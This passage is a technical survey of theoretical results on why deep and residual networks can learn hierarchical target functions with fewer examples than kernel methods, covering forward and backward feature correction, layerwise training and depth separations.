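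The proof goes one step beyond the NTK. Let W⁰ and V⁰ be the starting weights of the two hidden layers, and let W and V be the changes that training makes to them. For a given input x, let D_w and D_v be diagonal matrices of zeros and ones that record which ReLUs are switched on at the start. If no ReLU ever switched, and if we ignore biases, the output would be

a D_v (V⁰ + V) D_w (W⁰ + W) x,

where a contains the output weights. Multiplying this out gives four terms. One contains only starting weights. Two are linear in the changes, a D_v V⁰ D_w W x and a D_v V D_w W⁰ x, and they make up the NTK approximation. The fourth is a D_v V D_w W x, in which the changes to the two layers multiply each other.

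This fourth term is negligible in the regime that NTK proofs use. Allen-Zhu and colleagues work in a regime where the network learns through it, and they use random signs to remove the linear terms. For each neuron in the first hidden layer, training multiplies the changes to its incoming and outgoing weights by the same random sign. The two signs cancel in the fourth term, which is quadratic in these changes, but not in the linear terms, which therefore average to zero.

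The loss contains a product of V and W, so the optimisation problem is no longer convex. The proof shows that wherever the loss is well above that of the best target network, some small change to the weights reduces it, so SGD with added noise doesn't get stuck at a saddle point. The algorithm also needs weight decay, random perturbations that smooth out the kinks of the ReLU, and an explicit penalty on the weights.

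This takes the network out of the NTK regime, but it does not separate it from kernels in general. Written out in full, the quadratic term is a sum over second-layer neurons i, first-layer neurons j and input coordinates l of

(Vᵢⱼ Wⱼₗ) · aᵢ [D_v]ᵢ [D_w]ⱼ xₗ.

Only the factor in brackets changes during training. The rest is a feature that depends on the input and the random starting weights, and with m neurons in each layer there are m²d such features. The proof shows that a quadratic term of this form can approximate any target in the class, so a linear predictor over polynomially many fixed features can too. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, note that one could learn these functions by linear regression over such features, with a constraint on the coefficients that favours low rank.

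The sample bound also grows quickly when functions are composed. If the inner function has complexity C and Φ is a polynomial of degree p, the composition has complexity about Cᵖ, and the number of examples required by the bound grows at least as fast as C²ᵖ.

### The target and the residual network

In 2019, Allen-Zhu and Li found a class of targets for which the cost of composition disappears and every kernel method does worse than the network. The labels are vectors with k entries, and the target is

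H(x) = F(x) + αG(F(x)).

F maps the d input coordinates to k numbers, and G maps those to k others. Both are two-layer networks with smooth activations. The factor α is small, so most of the label comes from the base signal F, and the composite signal αG(F) is a correction to it.

The learner is a residual network, which means that a skip connection adds the output of an earlier layer directly to that of a later one. In the form used for the proof, it computes

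out₁(x) = A σ(Wx + b₁),

out(x) = out₁(x) + A σ(V out₁(x) + b₂),

where σ is the ReLU and W and V now stand for the full weight matrices. A is a random matrix that turns m neurons into k numbers and stays fixed. The second hidden layer receives only the k numbers in out₁(x). The network's structure therefore mirrors the target's, with one layer available for F and the other for G.

The training algorithm is online SGD on the squared loss. It starts from a random initialization and updates both hidden layers at every step, without the penalties and perturbations used in the 2018 algorithm.

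Write C_F and C_G for the complexities of F and G. For a polynomial of one variable, the complexity is a weighted sum of the sizes of its coefficients, in which higher degrees count for more. The theorem covers every input distribution, with F and G suitably scaled. For any loss δ above roughly (αC_G)⁴, SGD reaches a loss of order δ with about

C_F²/δ²

examples, up to logarithmic factors. The complexity of the composition G(F) does not appear in this bound. The width and running time are polynomial in the complexities and in 1/α. If no target of this form fits the labels exactly, the final loss is at most a constant times that of the best one, plus the same fourth-power term.

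### How the two layers divide the work

Suppose G(F(x)) has size about one. A predictor that learns F perfectly and ignores G then has an error of size α and a loss of order α². The network reaches α⁴ in the following way:

1. The first hidden layer learns F, the simpler and stronger signal. It can't represent αG(F) with so few examples, so out₁(x) differs from F(x) by about α.
2. The skip connection passes out₁(x) to the output, and the second hidden layer receives it as input.
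3. The second layer learns αG as a function of only k numbers. Its inputs are off by about α and G is smooth, so its output is off by about α times α.

With α = 0.1, the loss falls from about 0.01 to about 0.0001, ignoring constants. Allen-Zhu and Li call this process forward feature learning.

Taken separately, each layer stays close to its linearised model and so behaves much like a kernel method. But the second layer's features are functions of out₁(x), which training has already fitted to the labels, unlike the features of a kernel fixed in advance. *Optimization and Adaptive Generalization of Three layer Neural Networks* gives a related bound for another three-layer network, trained by a variant of SGD. The bound automatically selects the best kernel from a family that includes the NTK.

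The proof compares the current weights with a reference point (W\*, V\*) near the start. At this point, the first layer would compute F(x), and the second would compute αG(out₁(x)) for whatever out₁ the network currently has. The inner product of the gradient with the displacement from the reference point is at least

½ ‖H(x) − out(x)‖² − 2 ‖Err‖²,

where Err has size about α². While the squared error is well above α⁴, a gradient step therefore brings the weights closer to the reference point on average. They start at a distance of order C_F from it and can't get closer than zero, which limits how many steps can have a large loss. This gives the bound of C_F²/δ² steps.

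### Why both layers have to train together

If the first hidden layer were trained and then frozen before the second was trained, the second layer could not, in general, correct the first layer's error. The frozen layer would compute F(x) + e(x), where the error e has size α, and the skip connection would copy this error into the output. To cancel it, the second layer would have to recover e(x) from its only input, the sum F(x) + e(x), which is impossible in general. For example, if x₁ and x₃ are independent Gaussian variables and the first layer has learned x₁ + 0.1x₃ in place of x₁, no function of that sum gives a good estimate of x₃.

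When both layers train together, the first continues to update based on the error of the whole network. As the second layer learns the composite signal, the first can correct the part of e that remains in the output.

But joint training controls only the sum of the two layers. The first layer may compute F(x) + αR(x) for some function R while the second computes αG(F(x)) − αR(x), so that the sum is correct even though out₁ is off by α. The theorem does not rule this out, so the error in the second layer's inputs may never fall below α, and adding examples cannot bring the guaranteed loss below order α⁴.

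### The lower bound for kernels

For the other half of the separation, Allen-Zhu and Li use inputs whose first d₁ coordinates are independent random signs, up to scale, and whose remaining coordinates can have any distribution. F picks out k of the d₁ signs, and every entry of G is the product of those k signs. A kernel can easily learn F, but the product could be any of "d₁ choose k" orthogonal functions.

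Any kernel method with at most a thousandth as many examples as there are products has a loss above α²/16 on at least 99% of the targets, by the counting argument for fixed features. The network needs about k²d/α⁸ examples to reach a loss of α⁴ times a factor exponential in k.

When k is constant, d₁ is proportional to d, and α = d^(−0.1), the network needs about d^1.8 examples to bring its loss below α^3.9. A kernel method's loss stays above α²/16 even with that number raised to the power k/2, because the result, d^(0.9k), is still far below d^k. For k = 2, this is the same d^1.8 examples, and the gap is slight. For k = 10, kernels fail even with d⁹ examples, while the network still needs about d^1.8.

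A companion theorem limits the number of features instead of the number of examples. For large enough k, a linear predictor fails even when its number of features is the square of the network's running time. A linear method normally spends at least one operation on each feature, so it also needs more time than the network to succeed.

However, the theorem requires α to be below 2^(−O(k)), with an unspecified constant in the exponent. Even if that constant were 1, α = d^(−0.1) would meet the condition for k = 4 only when d exceeded 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹².

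The separation also depends on the labels having several entries. With k = 1, F would pick out a single sign, and a kernel could learn the target from about d examples.

### A degree-10 example

Allen-Zhu and Li illustrate the saving with two linear features. The inputs are Gaussian with variance 1/d in each coordinate, and F(x) = (w₁·x, w₂·x), where w₁ and w₂ have length √d. G is a degree-10 polynomial with constant coefficients, such as the difference of the tenth powers of the two features. Then C_F is of order √d, and C_G is constant up to logarithms. For constant α, the network therefore learns H to within an error of order α² from about d examples.

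Earlier guarantees, including that of Allen-Zhu and colleagues, depend on the complexity of the whole composition, which is (√d)¹⁰. The number of examples they require is the square of this, d¹⁰, for any error much smaller than α. With d = 1,000, that is 10³⁰ examples, compared with 10³ for the residual network.

The dependence on α reduces this advantage. At a loss of α⁴, the bound C_F²/δ² is d/α⁸, so with α = 0.1 the network's count rises to 10¹¹, which is still far below 10³⁰.

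But the task is not hard for other methods. Allen-Zhu and Li mention that matrix sensing, a technique for recovering a low-rank matrix from linear measurements, needs about d⁵ examples for the difference of tenth powers. On these Gaussian inputs, ordinary linear regression of the labels on x does better still. It recovers w₁ and w₂ because a tenth power is an even function and so is uncorrelated with the coordinates of x. This leaves only a polynomial in two known variables to learn. The single-step method of Damian and colleagues for two-layer networks would also find both directions, from about d² examples. The example therefore shows how much the theorem improves on earlier distribution-free guarantees, but it is weaker evidence that the task requires a three-layer network.

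### A kernel used twice, and the need for a small α

In their 2020 paper, Allen-Zhu and Li describe a two-step kernel method that matches their 2019 result. The first step fits a kernel predictor F′ that is within α of F. The second step gives another kernel method both x and F′(x), and fits F(x) + αG(F′(x)) to the labels. Because F′ is off by α, the second fit has an error of about α². The second step learns F again, much as the network's first layer keeps training alongside the second. As with the recursive feature machine, the lower bound does not apply, because the second set of features depends on the labels.

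The other weak point is the assumption that α is small. The theorem requires α to be below about 1/C_G, and the definition of C_G contains a large constant, for which the paper suggests 10,000. A single tenth power with coefficient one then has a complexity of 110,000, so α would have to be below about 10^(−5), with the remaining constants set to one. The guaranteed loss (αC_G)⁴ would be smaller than α², the loss from ignoring G, only if α were below about 10^(−10).

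These numbers probably reflect a loose proof, since a network in the paper's simulations learns the composite signal with α = 0.3. But some gap between the two signals does seem necessary. If α were of order one, the first layer's error would be as large as F, and the second layer would have no useful input. Learning the composite signal also became practically impossible in the simulations once it was stronger than the base signal.

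### Backward feature correction

The 2020 paper shows that the error can fall below α⁴ for a different class of target functions. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the earlier layers' features become more accurate as the later layers learn. They call this backward feature correction.

They explain the idea with the target

x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + α[(x₁⁴ + x₃)² + (x₂⁴ + x₄)²].

The activation is z², and the network receives the squares of the inputs along with the inputs themselves. Its first trainable layer can therefore represent polynomials of degree 4, and the next layer polynomials of degree 8. Ideally, the first trainable layer would learn x₁⁴ and x₂⁴ for the next layer to use.

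On its own, however, this layer fits the best degree-4 polynomial to the whole target, including the part it cannot represent. For some input distributions, the result is (x₁² + αx₃²)² + (x₂² + αx₄²)², whose features are off by α. The next layer can still use them to reproduce the bracketed part of the target, and since that part carries a factor α, its error is only about α². This shrinks the signal that the first trainable layer can't fit from size α to size α². Further training reduces the unwanted terms from αx₃² and αx₄² to about α²x₃² and α²x₄². The better features let the next layer fit its part more accurately, and the cycle repeats. With α = 0.1, the errors go from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001. In the actual algorithm these rounds overlap, because the earlier layer keeps training alongside the later one.

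In the 2019 setting, the ambiguity over R blocked this improvement. Here the degrees of the polynomials help resolve it. The highest-degree terms in the output can come only from the last layer, so once the total error is small, that layer's highest-degree coefficients must be close to the target's. Those coefficients determine its weights up to certain symmetries, and the terms that arrive through a skip connection resolve the remaining ambiguity. A small loss alone is not enough because other networks can fit the target equally well with entirely different features, so the proof has to follow SGD and show that it never reaches those networks.

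A second difficulty is that a layer can fit its part of the target in a form that is useless to the next layer. For instance,

x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ = (x₁² + 2x₂²)²/5 + (2x₁² − x₂²)²/5,

but a network with only the two neurons on the right can't recover x₁⁴ by itself. With many neurons of the form (ax₁² + bx₂²)² and random coefficients a and b, it can. In this proof, the purpose of extra width is therefore to give the next layer a richer set of features.

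### The theorem for deeper networks

The full target has L layers and a single output,

G\*(x) = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ · (sum of the outputs of layer ℓ), with ℓ running from 2 to L.

Layer ℓ has degree 2^ℓ, and its strength α_ℓ decreases with ℓ, starting from α₂ = 1. In the 2019 targets, the label gives the vector F(x) to within an error of α. Here the label is a single number that doesn't give the intermediate features, so the network has to learn them.

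Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a variant of SGD brings the error below any ε with a number of examples and steps polynomial in d/ε. They also bound the features. If the first ℓ layers together fit the target with error ε, then the features of an earlier layer j have an error of at most about

√(α²_{ℓ+1} + ε²) / α_j.

Suppose three successive layers have strengths 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Ignoring constants, the features of the strongest layer have an error of 0.1 if it trains alone, 0.01 once the second layer has learned its part, and ε once the third has too.

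Kernel methods need d^(Ω(2^L)) examples to reach even an error of d^(−0.01). Two-layer networks with polynomial activations of degree 2^L need either that many examples or that much running time. If L grows with d, this bound exceeds every polynomial in d, whereas the gap in the 2019 theorem is only between one polynomial and a larger one.

Allen-Zhu and Li also argue, but don't prove, that applying a kernel method repeatedly would fail because it would lack backward correction. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves that training residual networks one layer at a time does work for some hierarchical targets. Each step is essentially equivalent to fitting a linear classifier to random features of the current representation.

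### What the stronger result assumes

The result now holds only for some input distributions. The proof relies on inferring coefficients from the loss, so under the input distribution, a polynomial with a small average square must also have small highest-degree coefficients. Polynomials must also stay close to their means most of the time. Gaussian inputs and certain mixtures of Gaussians satisfy both conditions.

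The target has to satisfy several conditions as well:

- Each layer must be weaker than the one before by a factor that is a power of d. Allen-Zhu and Li call this an information gap. In a two-class version of the problem, layer ℓ affects the label on only about a fraction α_ℓ of the inputs, which they consider natural for image data, where the hard cases are few.
- The weight matrices must be well-conditioned, so that no layer nearly erases part of what it receives.
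- There must be at least one skip connection of a particular kind, which excludes plain feedforward targets.
- The depth L must grow more slowly than log log d, which is about 2.6 when d is one million.
- The layers must be very narrow. In the simplest version of the theorem, even the most favourable constants limit the first trainable layer of the target to d^(1/81) neurons. It can have two neurons only if d is at least 2⁸¹, or about 2 × 10²⁴.

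The training procedure also differs more from ordinary SGD than the 2019 procedure did. It adds each layer once the loss has fallen below a threshold, and the earlier layers keep training. Every layer has a wide weight matrix and a narrow one. Penalties keep the two consistent, and a matrix decomposition initializes the narrow one. A grid search finds the strengths α_ℓ and the pattern of connections. Allen-Zhu and Li use most of these devices to simplify the analysis, and they report that in practice adding layers in stages performs almost the same as training them all from the start.

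### Directions that only a later layer can reveal

In *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling*, Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) analyze another way later layers can help earlier ones, by revealing directions that the earlier layers could not detect at all. In backward feature correction, a later layer instead removes a signal that was distorting the earlier features.

Before the layers above have learned anything, an early layer responds mainly to the averages of yx and of the matrix yxxᵀ. Once an upper layer has learned something, backpropagation also multiplies the label by that layer's sensitivity ψ(x), which is how much the output changes when the layer's input changes. The early layer then responds to the average of yψ(x)x.

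An example is the target y = x₁ + h₃(x₁)x₂ with Gaussian inputs, where h₃ is the third Hermite polynomial. The average of yx points along x₁ and the average of yxxᵀ is zero, so neither identifies the x₂ direction. But if the upper layer's sensitivity ψ(x) is a function of x₁ with a nonzero component along h₃(x₁), the average of yψ(x)x₂ is not zero, and the early layer can find x₂.

Dandi and colleagues establish this kind of advantage in a Gaussian model with one visible direction and several hidden ones. To analyze how the weights grow, they assume very small starting weights and hold the surrounding layers fixed. The algorithm based on this analysis computes leading singular vectors instead of running SGD, so they compare two spectral methods, one with feedback from later layers and one without.

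## Functions learned in stages by three-layer and deeper networks

The theorems for residual networks require the composite part of the target to be weak. Other papers drop this requirement. In the simplest of their targets, the whole label is a function of a hidden feature,

f\*(x) = g(p(x)),

where p condenses the d inputs into one number, for example through a quadratic form xᵀAx, and g is a function of one variable. In exchange, these papers simplify the training. They use layerwise training, in which one stage fits the layer that should compute p, and the next stage keeps that layer fixed and fits g on top of it.

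If p has degree k and g has degree q, the target g(p(x)) has degree kq, and a kernel that depends only on inner products needs about d^(kq) examples to learn it on isotropic data. But p has only about d^k/k! coefficients. If a network could learn p first, about d^k examples might be enough to learn the whole target, because g depends on a single variable. Learning p first is difficult because the training labels are values of g(p(x)), not p(x).

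### Why the first stage finds the hidden feature

Take 100 independent Gaussian inputs and the quadratic feature

p(x) = (x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + … + x₉₉x₁₀₀)/√50,

which has mean zero and variance one. Let the label be p(x)³, a polynomial of degree 6. If the first stage fits a quadratic polynomial to these labels, we can work out by hand what it would find with unlimited data.

Write uⱼ for the j-th product in the sum, and multiply out the cube. A term with three different products, such as u₁u₂u₃, has no part of degree 2. In a term such as u₁²u₂, the factor u₁² has average one, so the part of degree 2 is u₂. The part of degree 2 in u₁³ is 9u₁. Adding everything up, the best quadratic fit to the labels is exactly

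(3 + 12/d) p(x) = 3.12 p(x).

So the fit recovers p up to a constant factor, using on the order of d² examples, or 10,000. The second stage then only has to fit a cubic in one variable.

When d is large, p is nearly Gaussian, so the variance of p³ is about 15, and the quadratic fit accounts for about 9 of that. A fixed kernel also reaches this accuracy with somewhat more than d² examples, but its error then stays near 40% of the variance until it has about d⁶ examples, which is 10¹² for d = 100. Methods that look for a few relevant directions don't help either, because the target depends equally on all 100 inputs. The average gradient outer product of p³ is a multiple of the identity, so a recursive feature machine would keep its original kernel.

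The same argument works for other functions g. Expand g in Hermite polynomials of z = p(x). The degree-1 term is a multiple of p. The higher terms h₂(p), h₃(p) and so on are almost uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree k or less in x. Informally, this is because a polynomial of degree k or less that is uncorrelated with p is usually close to jointly Gaussian with p, and uncorrelated jointly Gaussian variables are independent. The best degree-k fit to the labels is therefore close to a constant times p. By Stein's lemma, the constant is the average slope of g(z) for a standard Gaussian z. For z³ the slope is 3z², which averages 3, as in the example.

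Wang, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks*, turn this into a theorem by expanding g(p(x)) and bounding the low-degree part of each product. The remaining error is of order 1/√d. To see where such an error comes from, let p(x) = Σᵢ λᵢ(xᵢ² − 1), with half of the λᵢ equal to 1/√(2d) and the other half to −1/√(2d), and let g(z) = z + z². The degree-2 part of the label is

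p(x) + 4 Σᵢ λᵢ²(xᵢ² − 1).

The second term is unwanted. Its typical size is √(8/d), which is 28% of the size of p when d = 100 and 2.8% when d = 10,000. If p depended on only a few inputs, some λᵢ would be large, and the unwanted term would be comparable in size to p for any d.

The theorem therefore requires p to be a sum of about d pieces of similar size. Each piece is a polynomial of pure degree k in at most k directions of its own, and all the directions are orthogonal. Wang and colleagues conjecture that any p of pure degree k would suffice if its distribution is close to Gaussian. The theorem also requires the average slope of g to be non-zero, which rules out g(z) = z².

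### One gradient step or many

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks*, had already shown that a single gradient step can find a quadratic feature. Their network is

f(x) = (1/m₁) Σᵢ aᵢ max(wᵢ·σ(Vx) + bᵢ, 0),

where V is a random matrix that stays fixed. The training adapts the two-stage method of Damian and colleagues for two-layer networks: one large gradient step on the weights wᵢ, which start at zero, and then training of the output weights aᵢ on a second dataset.

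After the step, each wᵢ is proportional to the average of y σ(Vx) over the training examples. On a new input x′, every neuron in the second hidden layer therefore receives the same number, up to sign and bias. This number is proportional to the average of y K(x, x′), where K is the kernel of the random first layer.

For inputs uniform on a sphere, this average multiplies the degree-j part of the target by a factor of order d^(−j) or smaller. A function of xᵀAx is even, so it has no parts of odd degree, and subtracting the mean removes the degree-0 part. The degree-2 part therefore dominates the average, and it is nearly a multiple of xᵀAx, for the same reason as in the Gaussian example.

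Kernel regression has to undo the same shrinking. It fits the high-degree parts of the target by dividing by very small factors, which is why the quantity yᵀH⁻¹y in the NTK guarantee becomes so large. The gradient step finds the low-degree part without dividing by these factors, and the second stage recovers the high-degree parts by fitting g.

There must be enough examples for the filtered signal, which has size d^(−2), to exceed the sampling error. With n examples, that error is about √(c/n), where c is the largest of the filter's factors. For most activations σ, the constant part of σ makes c of order one, so n has to exceed d⁴. If σ has no constant or linear part, c falls to about d^(−2), and slightly more than d² examples are enough. Nichani and colleagues added this improvement in a 2025 revision.

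If g is a polynomial of degree q, a kernel needs about d^(2q) examples. Nichani and colleagues calculate that the 2018 theorem of Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang for three-layer networks would require d^(q+1) examples. They conjecture that the exponent also has to grow with q for two-layer networks.

Their theorem also covers functions g that are not polynomials, as long as g changes no faster than its input. But the bound on the loss then contains a term of at least d^(−1/6), which more data does not reduce. With constants set to one, this term is 0.32 for d = 1,000 and 0.1 for d = 1,000,000, while the label's mean square is at most one.

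Wang and colleagues take many gradient steps in the first stage instead of one, and allow features of any fixed degree k. In their network, an inner two-layer network computes a number u(x), and the output is u(x) plus an outer two-layer network applied to u(x). The first stage trains only the output weights of the inner network, while the outer network outputs zero. The second stage trains only the output weights of the outer network, on fresh examples. All other weights stay at their random starting values, so both stages are convex problems.

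For any α between 0 and 1, about d^(k+3α) examples reduce the loss to about d^(−α). With d = 1,000 and a quadratic feature, a loss of 0.1 corresponds to α = 1/3 and requires d³, or a billion, examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. If g is cubic, a kernel needs about d⁶, or 10¹⁸. As α approaches 0, the exponent for quadratic features approaches 2, which is the best possible for any method.

The inner activation must be a polynomial of degree k, so the user needs to know the degree of the feature in advance. This restriction keeps the first stage from fitting higher-degree parts of g(p(x)) that would distort the feature. As Wang and colleagues point out, each stage on its own is a kernel method, so the procedure resembles the two-step kernel method of Allen-Zhu and Li.

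### Several hidden features

If the target depends on several quadratic features, the first stage can miss most of them. For g(z₁, z₂) = z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂, the degree-2 part of the label is close to p₁(x) + p₂(x). The filter finds only this sum, which is not enough to separate the two features.

In *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials of Multiple Nonlinear Features with Three-Layer Networks*, Fu, Nichani and colleagues (2024) avoid this by requiring the degree-2 part of the target to be almost zero, as it is for the sum of the squares of r features, minus its mean. The information about the features then lies in the degree-4 part. They also require the average matrix of second derivatives of g to have full rank, much as Damian and colleagues do in their two-layer theorem for linear directions.

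The neurons of the second hidden layer now start from small random weights instead of zero. The inner activation again has no constant or linear part. As before, the algorithm takes one gradient step on the second hidden layer, then trains the output weights on fresh examples. The gradient step multiplies each neuron's starting vector by the same matrix, which has a large component for each pair of features. Because the starting vectors differ, the neurons end up with different mixtures of the r features, and a linear combination of these mixtures recovers each feature.

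If g has degree q, the first stage needs about d⁴ + d²r^(q+1) examples, whereas kernels need d^(2q). With d = 100, r = 2 features and q = 4, this is about 10⁸ examples instead of 10¹⁶. The network can then learn another polynomial of the same features from a number of examples that depends on d only through logarithms.

The bound also requires a first hidden layer with about d⁶r^(q+1) neurons, or about 3 × 10¹³ in this example. It includes an error term, r^(q+2)/d^(1/6), that more data does not reduce. For two features and q = 4, this term is 64/d^(1/6), which is below one only when d exceeds 2³⁶, or about 7 × 10¹⁰.

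The number of features can also grow with the dimension d. *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) studies targets that feed about d^ε random polynomials of degree k into a random quadratic form, then apply a function g to the result to get the label. The target's first layer has about d^(k+ε) parameters, so a similar number of examples might be enough. For k = 2 and g(z) = z, that would be about d^(2+ε) examples, compared with d⁴ for a kernel.

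They replace gradient descent with a sequence of matrix calculations:

1. For each input, list all Hermite polynomials of degree k in a long vector φ.
2. Average y(φφᵀ − I) over the examples, where I is the identity matrix, and take the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value. These give the estimated features.
3. Repeat the calculation with the estimated features in place of φ, using only degree 2, to estimate the quadratic form.
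4. Fit g by kernel regression in one variable.

Tabanelli and colleagues prove two parts of this argument, both for ε between 0 and 1/3. First, with somewhat more than d^(k+ε) examples, the matrix in step 2 has approximately the right entries along the true features. Second, step 3 recovers the quadratic form when given the true features. They conjecture that the leading eigenvectors in step 2 span the true features and that step 3 still works with estimated features. Until both conjectures are proved, the total of d^(k+ε) examples is a prediction. Simulations with ε = 1/2, outside the proved range, agree with it.

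Even the proved error bounds are small only when the dimension d is very large. They contain terms of about √(D³/d) and 1/√D, where D is the number of features. With 10 features in 10,000 dimensions, both terms are about 0.32 before logarithmic factors.

### Three layers compared with two

A lower bound for kernels does not show whether a two-layer network that learns its features could match a three-layer one. One way to rule this out is to prove that no two-layer network of reasonable size can approximate the target well, however it is trained. Such results are common, but many of their targets oscillate so strongly that gradient descent cannot learn them with a deeper network either.

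In *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (2022), Safran and Lee gave the first separation in which gradient descent provably succeeds with the stronger network. The target equals 1 if the length of x is at most λ and 0 otherwise, where λ is between 1 and 2. The learner has one hidden layer, and its output is clipped to the range from 0 to 1. They note that this is not strictly a three-layer network, because no weights follow the last non-linearity.

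Clipping makes the task much easier because the network's output before clipping only has to be at least 1 inside the ball and at most 0 outside, except in a thin shell around the boundary. Without clipping, a two-layer network has to produce two flat regions and a sharp edge by adding up neurons that each vary along only one direction.

For one heavy-tailed distribution of inputs, no algorithm can produce a two-layer network with a loss below order 1/d⁴ in less than exponential time. For another distribution, with bounded inputs, ordinary gradient descent on a two-layer network cannot get below a constant loss in less than exponential time. With the clipped output, gradient descent reaches any desired loss in polynomial time. It trains only the output weights, so the learner is effectively a single clipped neuron on random features. The number of examples is polynomial but very large, about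 d³⁶ according to Nichani and colleagues.

This result separates networks by depth, but it doesn't show an advantage over kernels in general. The only unknown in the target is the radius, so a kernel that compares the lengths of two inputs would make the problem one-dimensional.

In *Depth Separation with Multilayer Mean-Field Networks*, Ren, Zhou and Ge (2023) consider the target max(1 − ‖x‖, 0). Nichani and colleagues report that a multi-layer network learns it in the mean-field regime, where features change even at very large width. The network passes all its information through a single number between two of its layers. The proof relies on the target depending only on the length of x, and the number of examples is an unspecified polynomial in d. Ren, Zhou and Ge asked whether one could replace the length of x with the length of its projection onto an unknown subspace.

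Nichani and colleagues answer this for a similar target. Let S be a subspace of dimension d/2, and let xᵀAx be the squared length of the projection of x onto S minus the squared length of the rest, divided by √d. The target is max(xᵀAx, 0) minus its mean, on inputs that are uniform on a sphere. Their one-step algorithm learns it from somewhat more than d⁴ examples, up to an error of order d^(−1/6). A two-layer network with a loss of ε must have a width or a largest weight of at least about

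exp(C log(dε)/√ε)

for a positive constant C. This covers every way of training a two-layer network, and since gradient descent with a stable step size can't increase weights quickly, it also limits the running time.

For a constant ε, the bound is polynomial in d, so the separation appears only at small losses. At the three-layer network's error of d^(−1/6), the bound is d raised to the power (5/6)C·d^(1/12). This grows faster than any polynomial in d, but the exponent increases extremely slowly. With C = 1, it is 1.7 when d = 4,096 and 8.3 when d = 10¹².

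### Hierarchies with many levels

For every fixed depth L, *The Computational Advantage of Depth in Learning High-Dimensional Hierarchical Targets* (Dandi, Pesce and colleagues, 2025) proposed Gaussian targets that may require more than L layers. Accounts differ on how much the paper proved. According to Tabanelli and colleagues, it showed that deep networks learn such targets by gradient descent from far fewer examples than any shallow model. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, describe the need for depth as a conjecture and the guarantee as partial and conditional. The guarantee concerns weak recovery, which means finding features that correlate with the true ones better than chance. This more cautious account is probably more reliable, since it is more specific and two of its authors also wrote the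 2025 paper.

Ren and colleagues prove a complete training guarantee for random hierarchy models, which Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues introduced in 2024. These models generate data like a simple grammar, with the label as the starting symbol. One of m rules, chosen at random, replaces the label with s new symbols. Similar rules then replace each of those with s more, and so on for L rounds in total. The input is the final string of d = s^L symbols, and the learner is not given the intermediate symbols. Each group of s symbols can come from only one parent symbol.

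The learner is a convolutional network with L layers, which applies the same weights to every group of s neighbouring symbols. Training starts with the layer closest to the input, using ridge regression to predict the label from the first group of s symbols alone. The layer's output then approximates the probability of each label given that group. If two groups can come from the same parent symbol, they carry the same information about the label, so the layer gives them nearly the same output. Groups with different parents usually get different outputs. The next layer can therefore treat these outputs as the symbols one level up, although the network is never given those symbols.

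At the level closest to the input, the label probabilities for two groups with different parents typically differ by only about m^(−L/2). An average over N examples has an error of about 1/√N, so N must be about m^L. Higher levels have stronger signals and need fewer examples. The theorem confirms the m^L count, up to a polynomial in the model's other parameters.

With s = 2, m = 4 and L = 10, the input has 1,024 symbols and m^L is about one million. From simulations and informal arguments, Cagnetta and colleagues conjectured that shallow networks need about m^(s^L) examples, here 4¹⁰²⁴, or about 10⁶¹⁶. The theorem proves only that the deep network succeeds, so the separation between deep and shallow networks remains a conjecture.

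The training differs from ordinary practice in several ways. Each layer trains separately on fresh examples, using only one group from each, and has a direct connection to the label that bypasses the later layers. The user also has to know s so that the network's groups match the grammar's.

Ren and colleagues propose three conditions under which layerwise training should work:

- The label correlates with the lower-level features, so a lower layer can learn something before the higher ones have learned anything.
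- Fitting the label doesn't lead a lower layer to absorb parts of the target that belong to higher layers.
- A lower layer that fits its part of the target also ends up with features that the next layer can use.

For the targets g(p(x)), the first condition holds because g has a non-zero average slope, and the second holds because p is nearly Gaussian and the inner activation has limited degree. The second condition fails for the targets that Allen-Zhu and Li used to demonstrate backward feature correction, so the earlier layers had to keep training.

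### Labels for intermediate results

Extra labels can replace the requirement that the final label reveal the lower-level features. In Daniely's *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, every training example comes with the correct values of n labels. Each label is the sign of a low-degree polynomial, either in the input or in simpler labels. For example, a picture might have labels for curved lines and dark areas, for wheels and windows, and for cars.

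Layerwise SGD on a residual network learns all n labels from a polynomial number of examples, for any distribution of inputs. The algorithm doesn't require information about which labels are simpler than others. At each stage, the labels that depend on what the network has already learned become easy to learn, and the network can then use them as features.

The hierarchy can be far deeper than in the other theorems. For any polynomial-size circuit, one can construct a set of labels that includes the circuit's output and that the network learns efficiently. The circuit might compute a cryptographic function, which is probably impossible to learn from its output alone. Learning therefore depends heavily on the labels for the intermediate steps, and the theorem doesn't show that gradient descent could discover those steps without them.

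Daniely argues that such labels exist in practice, because people have labelled data at many levels of detail. In a simplified model, the labeller's brain is a circuit with d gates per level, and each extra label is a majority vote over k randomly chosen gates from one level. If the inputs are strings of d signs, somewhat more than k²d² of these labels per level are enough to create a learnable hierarchy. Real datasets also provide fewer labels than this model assumes, since an example usually comes with only one of the labels that apply to it.

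### Products of 2, 4, 8 and more signs

Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, prove both halves of a separation for networks with more than three layers, without intermediate labels. The inputs are d independent random signs, where d is a power of 2. For d = 8, one of their targets is

f\*(x) = (1/√3) [ (x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈)/2 + (x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈)/√2 + x₁x₂⋯x₈ ].

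Every level contributes the same share of the variance. Any pairing of the inputs is possible at the first level, and any pairing of the products is possible at each later level, so the learner has to discover the pairings.

Searching directly for the long products is hopeless when d is large, but each one is a product of two shorter ones that also appear in the target. A learner that has found one level only needs to test pairs of what it has found. With 16 inputs, the numbers are:

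| Signs in the product | Products in the target | All possible products of this length | Pairs to test, given the level below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 120 | 120 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,820 | 28 |
| 8 | 2 | 12,870 | 6 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

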